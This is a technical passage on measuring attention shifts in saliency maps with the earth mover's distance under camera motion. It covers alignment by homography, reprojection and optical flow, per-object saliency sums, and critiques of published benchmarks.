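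The compensated distance in pixels also depends on which view we compare the maps in. If the camera in case D had panned 15 degrees to the left and the saliency had still ended up on the door, the distance would be 149 pixels in the first view and 183 in the second, where the cup and the door are further off the axis. Measuring the ground distance as an angle avoids this dependence for a camera that only turns, because turning it doesn't change the angle between two lines of sight. With pixels, it's best to use the same rule for every pair, such as always moving the earlier map into the later view.

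### Why the image doesn't slide as one piece

A pan moves different pixels by different amounts, so sliding one map over the other can't fully compensate for it. A 5-degree pan moves a point at the image centre by 320 × tan 5° ≈ 28 pixels, but it moves a point that goes from 40 to 45 degrees off the optical axis by 320 × (tan 45° − tan 40°) ≈ 51 pixels. If the camera instead rolls 5 degrees about its optical axis, the centre stays where it is, while points 300 pixels to the left and right of it move 26 pixels in opposite directions.

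When the camera changes position, an object's shift in the image also depends on its distance. If the camera moves 10 cm sideways, an object 1 metre away shifts by 320 × 0.1/1 = 32 pixels, and one 10 metres away shifts by about 3. Sliding the map by 32 pixels would line up the near object but put the far one 29 pixels out of place.

### Using the camera's pose and the depth

The most complete correction uses the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, at both moments. It also needs the depth Z of each pixel, which is how far in front of the camera the visible surface lies. Let x and y be a pixel's offsets from the image centre and f the focal length. In the first camera's coordinates, the surface point at that pixel is

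P = Z · (x/f, y/f, 1).

A rotation R and a shift t convert this to the second camera's coordinates, P′ = RP + t. The point then appears at

x′ = f · P′₁/P′₃ and y′ = f · P′₂/P′₃,

where P′₁, P′₂ and P′₃ are the three coordinates of P′. For a move of 10 cm to the right, R changes nothing and t = (−0.1, 0, 0) metres, so x′ = x − 0.1f/Z. This gives the 32 and 3 pixels above.

On a robot arm, the camera's pose can be calculated from the joint positions. *WARP-VLA* (2026) tests robot policies with altered wrist-camera positions. For one comparison method, it updates the camera pose at every step by combining the gripper's current pose with the camera's fixed position on the gripper. If the camera mount slips by 1 degree unnoticed, the correction is wrong by about 6 pixels at the image centre and 11 near the edge.

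Depth errors matter most for near objects. After the 10 cm move, an object 1 metre away whose measured depth is 1.2 metres would get a correction of 27 pixels instead of 32. Errors at outlines are worse. If a pixel on the rim of the cup gets the depth of a wall 10 metres away, its saliency moves 3 pixels instead of 32.

The formula also assumes that the scene stands still. A robot's gripper breaks this assumption because it moves with a wrist camera. In the earlier example with a cup and a gripper, compensation lines up the cup but wrongly moves the gripper's 40 per cent of the mass by about 149 pixels, which creates a false distance of 0.4 × 149 ≈ 60 pixels. We can avoid this error by masking out the gripper so that compensation leaves its saliency in place.

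Compensation can make a coarse map look less stable. In a 7 × 7 map with cells about 91 pixels wide, a cup at the centre stays in the middle cell during a 5-degree pan, so the two maps are identical. Moving the first map by 28 pixels to compensate for the pan gives a compensated distance of 28 pixels, although the model still relies on the same cup. Compensated distances much smaller than a cell are therefore weak evidence of a change of attention.

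### When the camera only turns

If t is zero, Z is a factor of all three coordinates of P′ and cancels in the division, so we can compensate for the camera's rotation without knowing any depths. The map from one image to the other is then a homography, which multiplies (x, y, f) by a 3 × 3 matrix and divides the result by its third coordinate.

Hazoglou and Hylton (2019), in *Integrating Motion into Vision Models for Better Visual Prediction*, used this correction for a webcam on a motorised turret. If the pan angle changes from θ₁ to θ₂ and the tilt angle from φ₁ to φ₂, the rotation is

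T = Rₓ(φ₂) · R_y(θ₂ − θ₁) · Rₓ(φ₁)⁻¹.

The compensation undoes the old tilt, turns by the difference in pan, and applies the new tilt. The equation gives only the three rotated coordinates, so anyone who uses it has to add the division by the third. The system predicted the next video frame and pointed the camera at places where the prediction was poor. Without compensation, the camera's own movement caused prediction errors, and the turret could get stuck swinging between two tables. With compensation, prediction improved substantially on both the 50,000 training frames and the 50,000 test frames. This supports the geometry, though the study didn't apply it to saliency maps.

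The correction depends on matching each frame with the motor angles at the moment it was taken. Hazoglou and Hylton's turret could turn at up to 300 degrees per second without a load, and their camera took 120 frames per second. At full speed, an angle reading one frame late is wrong by 2.5 degrees, or 14 pixels at the centre of the invented camera's image. They kept only the latest frame in the buffer so that the frames matched the motor angles.

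The formula also doesn't account for the turret shifting the camera's position slightly as it turns. If the lens sits 5 cm in front of the axis, then after a 25-degree pan, an object that started 1 metre straight ahead appears about 8 pixels from where the formula predicts. For a distant object, the error is negligible.

Without pose data, a program can estimate a homography from the images. *Zero-Parameter Geometric Gating for Temporally Stable Low-Altitude UAV Video Semantic Segmentation* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) matches distinctive points between two drone frames and fits the homography with RANSAC, which fits a homography to each of many small random samples of matches and keeps the one that agrees with the most points. A homography also works when the camera changes position over a flat scene, such as fields seen from the air. In a cluttered kitchen, it may align the far wall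 but misalign everything on the table.

### Optical flow

Optical flow gives each pixel a displacement (Δu, Δv) between two frames. *Video Decomposition Prior* (2024) defines this displacement so that the pixel at (u, v) in the first frame has the same brightness as the pixel at (u + Δu, v + Δv) in the second. Optical flow requires only the video and allows each part of the image to move differently.

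Flow includes object motion as well as camera motion. Suppose the camera is still, someone slides the cup 149 pixels across the image, and the saliency follows it. Compensating by pose leaves a distance of 149 pixels, while compensating by flow leaves zero. Flow is therefore better for testing whether the model still relies on the same object, and pose is better for testing whether its saliency has moved to another place in the room.

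The flexibility of flow also makes it noisier. Yang and colleagues quote results by Vincent, Kim and Meeß, who measured how consistent a segmentation model's labels were from frame to frame in real drone video. Consistency was 79 per cent without using earlier frames, 82 to 83 per cent for two flow-based methods, and 92 per cent for one homography-based method. This favours homographies for flat ground seen from above, although the methods also differ in other ways.

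The new experiment by Yang and colleagues is much weaker evidence. They report 62 per cent consistency with flow and 92 per cent with a homography, but they also say that their frame pairs are identical copies with no real motion and that such pairs can't be used to measure consistency. Their method uses the homography in parts of the image where it fits well and flow elsewhere. This is sensible for scenes with both a flat floor and moving objects, but in their test, assigning the two at random produced equally accurate labels.

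Parts of a new frame may have been hidden in the old one, so they have no correct match. The usual test is to follow a pixel forward by the flow and then back, and check that it returns to where it started. If it goes 40 pixels to the right and returns only 12, something is wrong with the match. *Learning Temporal 3D Semantic Scene Completion via Optical Flow Guidance* (2025) uses this check on driving video. *Artistic style transfer for videos and spherical images* (2017) gives zero weight to newly uncovered areas and to motion boundaries, where neighbouring pixels move differently. Discarding motion boundaries is risky for saliency maps because gradient saliency often lies along outlines, so much of the saliency on the object of interest could be lost.

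Flow becomes less reliable over long intervals. The robot that Duan and colleagues studied takes 50 control steps between policy queries. If each step has a video frame, one could chain 50 flow estimates, but a steady error of half a pixel per frame would add up to 25 pixels.

For networks that take a whole video clip as input, the explanation method can include the tracking. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) covers part of the picture with a rectangle that follows the object by optical flow, and measures how much the network's output changes. Each score then refers to the same moving region throughout the clip.

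Even perfect alignment removes only the geometric effect of the camera's movement. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) concludes that camera motion can change the actions a robot policy predicts even when nothing in the physical task has changed. A model may therefore rely on a cup's handle from one side and on its rim from another. The compensated distance should then be above zero, even though the camera's movement caused the change in attention.

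### Saliency that leaves the frame

Suppose a cup and a lamp are 200 pixels apart and each has half the saliency mass. The camera turns, the lamp leaves the frame, and the scores on the cup stay the same. Scaling the second map to sum to one gives the cup all the mass. Even after perfect alignment, half the mass has to move 200 pixels, so the EMD is 100 pixels although the model's reliance on the cup hasn't changed.

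Restricting both maps to the shared field of view before scaling them solves this problem. Here, that removes the lamp from the first map, so both maps have all their mass on the cup and the distance is zero. *OneFixer* (2026) follows a similar rule when it compares successive frames of driving video. It aligns the frames by optical flow, excludes every sample that falls outside the image, and averages the difference over the remaining pixels. Unbalanced transport could also delete the lamp's mass for a penalty, but it wouldn't use our knowledge of which parts of the scene have left the view.

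The result needs two more numbers. The lost share is the part of the first map's mass that has no counterpart in the second image, which is 0.5 in this example. The new share is the part of the second map's mass on things that weren't visible before. Suppose a robot turns towards a door that was outside the first image, and 90 per cent of the saliency moves there while the rest stays on the cup. The compensated distance within the shared view is zero, and the switch shows up only in the new share, which is 0.9. If either share is large, the distance describes only a small part of the saliency.

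The shared view shrinks quickly as the camera turns. After a 25-degree pan, the two views share 436 of the 640 columns at mid-height, and after 45 degrees they share half. Hazoglou and Hylton filled the blank part of the aligned frame by extending the edges of the old image. Doing the same to a saliency map after a 25-degree pan could copy the last column's scores across the other 204 columns, adding mass that neither map contained.

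The size of the field of view can also affect how much saliency there is to compare. In *Comparison of Visual Saliency for Dynamic Point Clouds*, Zhou, Viola and colleagues (2025) found that people's gaze covered a significantly smaller part of four moving human figures in an augmented-reality headset than in a virtual-reality one. They suggest that the augmented-reality headset's narrower view, about 52 degrees instead of 110, may be one cause.

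Scaling can also create false changes between cameras. The view shares that Duan and colleagues report depend on which views are valid at each step. In their basket-stacking example, leaving out the fixed view would raise one wrist view's share from 0.59 to 0.69 and the other's from 0.26 to 0.31, with no change in the sensitivity of either.

It is also better to compute a separate EMD for each camera. *Adapting Video Models for Robot Control via Motion-guided Asymmetric Prediction* (Kim, Sung and colleagues, 2026) places two external views and a wrist view side by side on one canvas. An EMD on the whole canvas would depend on this layout, since moving mass from one view to another would add the distance between them. Kim and colleagues treat the wrist view separately for a different reason. They train their model to concentrate on regions that change between frames, but the camera's own motion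 can dominate those changes in the wrist view, so they don't use them to select regions there.

### Objects that grow

As a camera approaches an object, the object fills more pixels. Suppose a cup and a distant lamp each have half of the saliency mass. The camera then halves its distance to the cup, doubling the cup's width and height and quadrupling its area, while the lamp hardly changes. If every pixel keeps its score, the cup's share of the mass rises from 0.5 to 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the cup and the lamp are 200 pixels apart, camera motion alone adds 0.3 × 200 = 60 pixels to the EMD.

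Whether motion compensation removes the false 60-pixel distance depends on how the program moves the map. *Video Decomposition Prior* describes warping as sending each pixel's value forward to its new position. Applied to mass, this keeps the cup's total at 0.5, so the false distance remains. *OneFixer* instead looks up, for each pixel in the new view, the value at the matching place in the old one. The cup then has four times as many pixels with the same score, both maps have 0.8 of their mass on it, and the distance is zero.

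Looking up the scores would create the 60 pixels instead of removing them if the explanation method spreads a fixed total over however many pixels the object fills, as some might. One can check this by enlarging an object in a still image and seeing whether its saliency per pixel or its total stays about the same.

A zoom lens is easier to handle because it magnifies everything equally. Suppose the cup at the image centre has half the mass and a uniform background has the other half. After a twofold zoom, the background still fills the frame, so the cup's share rises to 0.8. Only the central quarter of the first image is still visible. Restricting the first map to that quarter leaves the cup with 0.5 and the background with 0.125, so the cup's share of the restricted map is also 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

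### Adding up saliency by object

We can track objects and add up the saliency on each one instead of aligning the maps. In cases A and B, all the saliency stays on the cup, and in C and D it moves to the door. This method doesn't need depth or camera pose, and it works when objects move by themselves. But it doesn't show whether the saliency moved within an object, such as from the cup's handle to its rim.

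Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, used such sums to stop robots before they fail. They studied four vision-language-action policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on ten simulated kitchen tasks. Each time the policy chose its next movements, they made a map of its attention weights, adjusted for their influence on the predicted action. They scaled the map to sum to one over the image patches and computed the share of object o as

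sₒ = Σₚ aₚcₚₒ,

where aₚ is the weight of patch p and cₚₒ is the fraction of that patch the object covers. A patch with a weight of 0.1 that is half covered by a bowl adds 0.05 to the bowl's share.

To compare tasks with different objects, they grouped the shares into four roles: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects, and the gripper. They compared how these shares changed during a run with how they changed during a successful run, using dynamic time warping, which can match one moment in the first run to several consecutive moments in the second. A robot that does the same things more slowly can therefore still match well. The monitor stopped the robot if the difference stayed above a threshold for 3 seconds. They set the threshold using only successful runs, aiming for 5 per cent false stops.

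The robots got 130 reworded instructions for the ten tasks. The monitor stopped 87 to 100 per cent of failed runs, depending on the policy, and 3 to 5 per cent of successful ones. The median stop came after 5 to 12 seconds of a 20-second run. These are good results, but two of the policies failed only 15 and 11 times. Applying the same time-warping method to the robot's actions, without any attention data, caught 72 to 100 per cent of failed runs, so the movements alone could have given much of the warning.

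Under the same stopping rule, a monitor that used only the named objects' share caught 40 to 82 per cent of failures, far fewer than the full monitor. Most of the masks came directly from the simulator. Replacing these, except the gripper's, with masks from an automatic segmentation program lowered performance by at most five percentage points. In most of the failures that the full monitor didn't catch, the policy attended to the right object but the robot physically missed it. Darwish and colleagues didn't report a test with a moving camera or a physical robot.

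Beylier and colleagues used object sums to study how game-playing agents develop during training. They computed saliency on the same 50 inputs each time, so any change in the sums came from the agent, not the images. Anyone comparing two versions of a model, rather than two moments in a video, can also remove camera motion by using the same inputs for both.

In Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out rows of bricks, two of the four learning algorithms produced agents with about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, while the other two produced agents with about 20 per cent. Changing the colour of the bricks severely damaged the performance of the first group and barely affected the second. Changing the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. In a version of Pong with two balls, agents mostly chose to play the ball that had received more saliency,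 even after the balls swapped colours.

The third set of experiments by Beylier and colleagues shows an advantage of object sums over the EMD. A simulated arm had to press coloured buttons, using a camera image and information about its own joints as input. Saliency on the buttons was significantly higher when their positions changed during training than when they stayed fixed. The researchers could compare the two kinds of input because a sum doesn't need a distance. The EMD would need a distance between a joint angle and a pixel, and there is no natural choice.

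Object shares still depend on size. In the example of the approaching camera, the cup's share still rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Dividing each share by the object's area in pixels restores the original one-to-one ratio between the cup and the lamp, if the scores per pixel haven't changed. Beylier and colleagues deal with the effect of size by comparing agents under controlled conditions. An object that leaves the frame has no share to measure, so the result still has to include the lost share.

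### Placing saliency on the scene itself

If a depth map or a three-dimensional model of the room is available, we can attach each pixel's saliency to the surface it shows. The EMD can then use distances in the room. If the cup is 2 metres straight ahead and the door is 4 metres away and 25 degrees to the right, a switch of attention between them gives an EMD of about 2.3 metres from any viewpoint. A pan gives zero as long as the saliency stays on the cup.

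Zhou and colleagues did something close to this with human gaze. They showed 24 people in virtual reality 19 moving human figures, each made of a point cloud (a set of coloured points in space). The viewers started 1.5 metres from the centre of the virtual room and could walk around freely. For every frame, the researchers placed the recorded gaze on the figure's points and combined the results from all viewers. Because they stored the saliency on the figure rather than the display, a viewer's head movement didn't shift the map.

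For five of the figures, they compared these maps with maps from an earlier experiment in which people judged the quality of the images. They sorted the points into 30 bins by saliency score and computed the EMD between the bins, with the ground distance

λ|hᵢ − hⱼ| + (1 − λ) · (distance in space),

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the scores of two bins and λ was 0.5. The distance in space runs between the average positions of the points in each bin. They turned the EMD into a similarity score and found that it varied less from frame to frame than the Pearson correlation did. The clearest differences were for three of the five figures. Both measures showed low similarity between the two viewing tasks.

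Zhou and colleagues attribute the steadier EMD to its use of distance, but their binning may also have contributed. If the face and the shoes have equal scores, they fall into the same bin, whose average position lies between them. Saliency could therefore move from both ends of the body towards the middle with little effect on the EMD. For explanation maps, it would be safer to give each small piece of the surface its own mass and use only spatial distance.

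The experiment shows that saliency maps can be collected from freely moving viewpoints, but it doesn't test whether a map stays in place when one camera moves. The two maps in each comparison belonged to the same frame of the same figure. Comparing different frames of a moving figure would also require knowing which points correspond between them.

Errors at outlines can be large in three dimensions. Suppose the cup is at 1 metre and the wall behind it is at 4 metres. If 10 per cent of the cup's saliency spills past its edge onto the wall, that alone changes the result by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 metres. A coarse map can put most of the cup's saliency on the wall. Surfaces hidden from one camera position also have to be excluded from both maps, like objects outside the frame.

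### Which method fits the available data

| Available data | Method | Main source of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed camera | raw EMD | moving objects count as a change |
| Camera that only turns, with known angles | homography from the angles | late angle readings; near objects if the lens is off the axis |
| Video of a flat or distant scene | homography from matched points | near or moving objects |
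| Camera pose and depth | reprojection of every pixel | wrong depths at outlines; moving objects, including the gripper |
| Video with moving objects and short intervals | optical flow | noise, hidden areas, drift over many frames |
| Object masks in every frame | saliency share of each object | object size; no record of movement within an object |
| Three-dimensional model of the scene | EMD on its surfaces, in metres | saliency that spills onto the background |
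| Two versions of a model | the same input images for both | the images may not represent normal use |
| Only the two saliency maps | raw EMD, with no conclusion about the cause | camera motion and a change of object look alike |

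## Reading the number, and what published uses have found

How much an earth mover's distance (EMD) of 28 pixels means, if anything, depends on the camera, the image size and how much the maps vary when nothing has changed.

### Units

The invented camera from earlier (640 × 480 pixels, focal length 320 pixels) gives these conversions:

| Movement of all the saliency | Pixels | Pixels after shrinking to 224 × 168 | Visual angle | Share of the diagonal |
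| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An object at the centre, after a 5° pan | 28 | 10 | 5° | 3.5% |
| From the cup to the door | 149 | 52 | 25° | 19% |
| From the centre to the side edge | 320 | 112 | 45° | 40% |

Measuring the distance in pixels is fine within one study. Visual angle is better for comparing two cameras, because cropping or zooming changes the distance as a share of the image diagonal but not the angle between two objects.

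Published scores don't always come with a unit. On the photographs that Bylinskii and colleagues used, a uniform map has an average EMD of 6.35 from the map of human fixations. The unit can't be full-size pixels, because 6.35 of those span less than a fifth of a degree, and a uniform map can't be that close to a map with a few peaks. Gide and colleagues mention that an earlier version of this benchmark capped the ground distance. Such scores can only be compared with others from the same benchmark.

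### Reference values

The lowest useful reference is the distance between repeated maps of the same frame. RISE hides random parts of the image, so two runs give slightly different maps. Because the EMD is never negative, these differences don't average out to zero. If a blob's position varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 pixels in each direction, two runs are about 9 pixels apart on average, even though the frame is the same. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM normally give the same map for the same frame, so their repeat distance is zero, which is too optimistic. For these methods, successive frames from a still camera in front of a still scene are a fairer test because they include the camera's sensor noise.

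Bylinskii and colleagues estimated a similar limit for human gaze. They used the fixations of n people to predict those of n others, raised n from 1 to 19, and extrapolated the results to infinitely many people. For RISE, one can split the random masks in half, make a map from each half, and add masks until the distance between the maps is small enough.

Maps of unrelated frames are at the other end of the scale. Bylinskii and colleagues tested this case with human data by using the fixation map of a different, randomly chosen photograph as the prediction.

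| Prediction | EMD (lower is better) | Share of the uniform map's EMD | Pearson correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One viewer's fixations | 3.48 | 55% | 0.53 |
| A blob at the image centre | 3.72 | 59% | 0.38 |
| Fixations from another photograph | 4.59 | 72% | 0.20 |
| A uniform map | 6.35 | 100% | 0.00 |

The centre blob contains no information about the photograph, yet its EMD is almost as good as a real viewer's. The correlation separates the two more clearly. Reporting an EMD of 3.7 on this benchmark without the centre blob's for comparison could easily make a useless prediction look good.

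The same thing happens with randomly placed spots. Two spots at independent random positions in a 640 × 480 image are on average 294 pixels apart, but a random spot is on average 216 pixels from the centre. A map that always marks the centre therefore scores about a quarter better than a random guess, even though it doesn't depend on the image.

A distance d can be rescaled as (d − r)/(u − r), where r is the distance between repeated maps and u is the distance between maps of unrelated frames. The result is 0 when two maps differ only as much as repeated ones, and 1 when they differ as much as unrelated ones. If r = 9 and u = 200 pixels, a distance of 28 becomes 0.10 and 149 becomes 0.73. Bylinskii and colleagues rescale their scores in much the same way, with the uniform map as the upper reference.

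In a video from a car, the road is in roughly the same part of every frame, so even unrelated frames from different streets can have similar maps. In that case u is small, and a rescaled distance of 1 doesn't mean much. For compensated distances, the maps of the unrelated frames should be aligned and cropped in the same way as the real pairs.

### Different changes with the same distance

All four of these invented changes give a W1 of 5 pixels:

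| Change | W1 | W2 | Shift of the centre of mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole map slides 5 pixels | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5% of the mass moves 100 pixels in one direction, the rest stays | 5 | 22.4 | 5 |
| A round blob widens from a standard deviation of 20 pixels to 24 | 5 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 2.3% of the mass of a central spot spreads evenly over the image | 5 | 35 | 0 |

The slide could come from the camera vibrating by less than one degree. The second change could mean that the model is starting to rely on another object. The widening might come from a different amount of smoothing, and the last change from a little extra noise.

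W1 and W2 together narrow this down. If a share m of the mass moves a distance D and the rest stays, then W1 = mD and W2 = √m · D. Solving for m and D gives

m = (W1/W2)² and D = W2²/W1.

For the second row, this gives a share of (5/22.4)² = 0.05 and a distance of 22.4²/5 = 100 pixels, which is correct. For the slide, it gives a share of 1 and a distance of 5 pixels.

The rule fails when several movements have different lengths. If 10% of the mass moves 40 pixels and another 2% moves 300, W1 is 4 + 6 = 10 and W2 is about 44. The formulas then give 5% of the mass moving 196 pixels, which matches neither movement.

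### Looking at the transport plan

The transport plan shows how much mass moves between locations, which the EMD alone does not. Bylinskii and colleagues draw the plan as an image, with places that lose mass in green and places that receive it in red. Brightness shows the amount moved times the distance. In the notation used earlier, location i of the first map contributes Σⱼ fᵢⱼdᵢⱼ, and these contributions add up to the EMD.

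If object outlines are available, we can break the EMD down by object. Suppose the cup has 80% of the saliency and the other 20% stays on the gripper. Then a fifth of all the saliency moves 149 pixels from the cup to the door, and the 60% left on the cup slides 10 pixels towards its handle. The EMD is 0.2 × 149 + 0.6 × 10 ≈ 36 pixels, and 83% of it comes from the switch to the door.

In the eight-cell example, W1 had two optimal plans for a shift of one cell. One plan slides all the mass by one cell, and the other keeps the mass in the shared cell in place and moves the rest by two cells. The relevant plan depends on whether the maps are aligned.

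If the camera has turned and the maps aren't aligned, the slide is more plausible, because everything in the scene moves together. After alignment, an object should be in the same place in both maps, so it makes more sense to leave its saliency there. For W1, we can get a plan that does this by subtracting the mass that the two maps share at each location and transporting only the rest, which doesn't change W1.

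Either way, the plan is the cheapest way to match two maps, and it doesn't record how the network's processing changed.

### Near misses and hedged bets

The EMD has been used on saliency maps longest in research on predicting where people look. Bylinskii and colleagues compared eight measures, and only the EMD increases with how far apart the salient regions are in the two maps. This is useful when the eye tracker's positions are slightly wrong, and the same argument applies when two camera views are slightly misaligned.

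EMD's penalty for spread-out predictions can outweigh their better overlap with the human map. In one published example, the more compact of two predictions gets the better EMD score even though it overlaps less with the human map. Histogram intersection favors the more spread-out prediction.

Less obviously, the EMD rewards hedging. Bylinskii and colleagues found that when people look at several places, a prediction somewhere between them can score better than one that gets some of the places exactly right. The cup and the door can illustrate this. Suppose each has half of the saliency in the reference map, as a round blob with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. A prediction with a single blob of the same width can go in either of two places:

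| Prediction | EMD | Histogram intersection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the cup | 75 pixels | 0.50 |
| On the empty wall halfway between the cup and the door | 59 pixels | 0.09 |

The EMD ranks the map that highlights the wall as the better match, although there is nothing to look at there. For an explanation map, this would be a serious mistake, since a map that correctly shows one of the two objects is more informative than one that shows neither. Histogram intersection ranks the two maps correctly.

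Human judgement doesn't clearly favour the EMD either. Bylinskii and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues showed people pairs of saliency maps and asked which looked closer to the true one. The ranking of models from these answers was closest to the rankings by Pearson correlation, histogram intersection and a relative of the correlation that uses individual fixations, and furthest from those by the EMD and KL. However, people mostly judge by the brightest spots and may overlook faint saliency that matters for other purposes.

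Bylinskii and colleagues recommend the correlation or the metric related to it for a general benchmark like theirs, partly because the EMD is slow to compute and hard to use as a training target. They suggest the EMD for detection tasks where some error in position is acceptable. Comparing maps from a moving camera is a similar task, but their study used only still photographs.

### Correcting for the image centre

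People tend to look at the middle of photographs, so a blob at the centre scores well. Gide and colleagues show a photograph for which a centred blob gets a better EMD than a model that analyses the image. They propose a "shuffled" EMD to correct for this centre bias.

The shuffled version compares the predicted map's brightness at the points where people looked in the photograph with its brightness at points where people looked in *other* photographs. The score is the EMD between the histograms of these two sets of brightness values. A higher score is better here, because a good map should be brighter at the points where people looked in this photograph. A blob at the centre is bright at both sets of points, so it scores low.

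This solves the centre problem but gives up the main advantage of the EMD, because the ground distance is now a difference in brightness rather than a distance in the image. A compact blob that misses all the fixations gets the same score whether it misses them by 100 pixels or by 300.

Another problem is that swapping light and dark in the predicted map mirrors both histograms and leaves the distance between them unchanged, so a map that marks exactly the wrong places can get a perfect score. Gide and colleagues point out this fault in an older shuffled measure based on KL and correct it by adding a sign, but their formula for the shuffled EMD has no such correction.

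They also checked whether each measure ranks the models in the same order on two collections of photographs. The shuffled EMD scored 0.87 on Kendall's coefficient of concordance, where 1 is perfect agreement. But with only two rankings, unrelated ones would average 0.5, and 0.87 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.74. Their shuffled version of the fixation-based correlation scored 0.93, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.85.

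Another correction keeps the positions. For each frame, it takes the average EMD between the frame's map and the references of all the frames in the set, then subtracts the EMD between that map and its own reference. A map that never changes then scores exactly zero on average, wherever its blob is. In the example with randomly placed spots, a perfect map would score 294 pixels and a central blob 0.

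When the camera moves, it's simplest to include the central blob as if it were another explanation method. If a real method's raw and compensated distances are similar to the blob's, its maps probably stay fixed in the frame instead of moving with the scene.

### Explanations with a known right answer

Some researchers build artificial images so that they know in advance which parts should matter. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues made 128 × 128 pixel images of circles, squares and crosses at random positions. In two of their three tasks, the correct output depends on the number of shapes of each kind, weighted 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The reference map gives each shape its weight. They trained a small network on 50,000 images and explained it with LIME, which hides parts of the image and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output.

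With the fewest hidden combinations, the EMD between LIME's maps and the reference ranged from 0.29 to 0.87. With all combinations, it fell to 0.07 to 0.09. With the exact formula for the output in place of the network, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.09. The paper describes these as almost perfect results.

These scores are hard to interpret. The scale supposedly runs from 0 to 1. If 1 meant the image diagonal, an EMD of 0.87 would mean that the mass moved 87% of the diagonal on average, whereas two random points in a square image are on average only 37% of the diagonal apart. The scale may be different, or some maps may have been nearly empty, in which case the formula's penalty for unequal totals would push the score towards 1. LIME also had an easy task, because the number of possible combinations implies that it hid whole shapes. It therefore hardly had to locate them, only to estimate how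 much each one mattered.

EMD and KL give conflicting results on one of the tasks, which is to decide whether one kind of shape outweighs another. With the exact formula and pictures of different shapes, this task had the second-best EMD of the six tests (0.039) but the worst KL (2.34). Miró-Nicolau and colleagues nevertheless write that it did worst on both measures.

In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) put similar shapes on textured backgrounds and compared 13 explanation methods by EMD and histogram intersection. The backgrounds were regular lines, a single wood texture, or textures drawn from a set of 5,640. Methods that trace the output back through the network produced noisier maps but were more accurate than methods that hide parts of the image and those in the Grad-CAM family. This ranking may depend partly on the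 measures, since EMD only slightly penalizes speckle close to a shape.

Gjølbye and colleagues looked at a harder problem, called a suppressor. Suppose one pixel contains a signal plus noise and a second pixel contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so a good model uses both pixels, although the second contains no information about the answer. Gjølbye and colleagues count saliency on such pixels as a false positive. Their method, PatternLocal, uses the training data to remove it. (By this standard, a map that shows everything the model uses would lose points.)

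They scored the maps by EMD and added a second measure, the share of the saliency outside the correct region, because a model may use only some of the informative pixels without making a mistake. Suppose the reference has equal saliency on the cup and the door, and the model uses only the cup. A correct map of this model has an EMD of 75 pixels from the reference, but none of its saliency is outside the correct region. The second measure's weakness is that it treats a miss by one pixel the same as a miss across the whole image.

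The two measures lead to different conclusions on brain scans with artificial lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues first used the whole maps and then only the parts with scores above 0.9. The EMDs here are in pixels, converted from fractions of the largest possible distance (about 180 pixels).

| Method | EMD, whole map | EMD, scores above 0.9 | Saliency outside the lesions, whole map | Saliency outside the lesions, scores above 0.9 |
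| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatternLocal | 30 pixels | 18 pixels | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 31 pixels | 35 pixels | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 pixels | 30 pixels | 89% | 54% |
| Sobel edge filter | 25 pixels | 50 pixels | 95% | 100% |

Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, has the better EMD on the whole maps. After thresholding, PatternLocal has the better EMD, even though Integrated Gradients still has far more of its saliency inside the lesions. This is probably because each scan has three to five lesions and the EMD penalises a map for missing any of them. PatternLocal's high scores are mostly close to the lesions but not on them. Integrated Gradients' high scores are on the lesions about half the time, though this varies widely between scans.

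Gjølbye and colleagues consider the thresholded comparison more realistic because people often look only at the most important regions. But they introduce it after a result unfavourable to their method, and they report only one threshold. They also tuned PatternLocal and LIME to minimise the EMD on separate images, whereas several competing methods had no settings to tune. The table is better evidence that thresholds matter than that either method is superior.

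Their tests also include shapes at random positions and orientations, which is the closest any of these benchmarks comes to a changing view. On these, with noise that creates suppressors, PatternLocal did much better than the other explanation methods but no better than simple edge filters. Edge filters don't use the model. They do well because the shapes have sharp edges, so a map made from the picture alone can have a small EMD from the reference. PatternLocal may also be difficult to use with a moving camera. Gjølbye and colleagues warn that it assumes some alignment between the training images, which ordinary photographs may not have.

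### Comparing maps of different images

In all of these benchmarks, both maps belong to the same image. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) compares maps of different images, which is closer to comparing frames from a moving camera. It groups images on which a classifier seems to use similar evidence. This can show, for example, that a hair-colour classifier uses the background across a whole group of portraits.

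For each image, the program averages the network's internal features across all grid positions, weighted by the Grad-CAM map, then groups images with similar averages. To check the method, Xuan and colleagues compared the Grad-CAM maps of each image's ten nearest neighbours by "Wasserstein similarity". The average similarity was 1.07, significantly higher than with features that ignore the Grad-CAM map. A similarity above 1 can't be one minus a distance, so this number has no obvious conversion to pixels.

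The transport distance is only a check here and doesn't determine the groups, which is probably fortunate. The weighted average describes what the network responds to and discards most information about where it is. If the same cup appears on the left in one photograph and on the right in another, the averages can be almost equal even though the transport distance between the maps is large.

The robot study by Ajith and Chamzas also compares attention maps from differing images, using Sinkhorn divergence. Its tasks involve rearranging objects, so a distance that grows when an object moves may be what the robot needs. But the same distance would also grow if the camera moved and every object stayed in place.

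### An experiment with a moving camera

No published study appears to have tested directly whether the EMD can detect a change in what a model relies on while the camera moves. The case for using it is partly mathematical, since a pure shift has a known effect that alignment can remove. The rest of the case relies on analogies with human gaze, artificial benchmarks and comparisons of different images.

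A direct test wouldn't be very difficult. A simulator could render several hundred rooms, each with a cup and a door whose colours are chosen independently at random. One network would learn to name the cup's colour and another the door's. Covering each object in turn would confirm that the first network depends on the cup and the second on the door.

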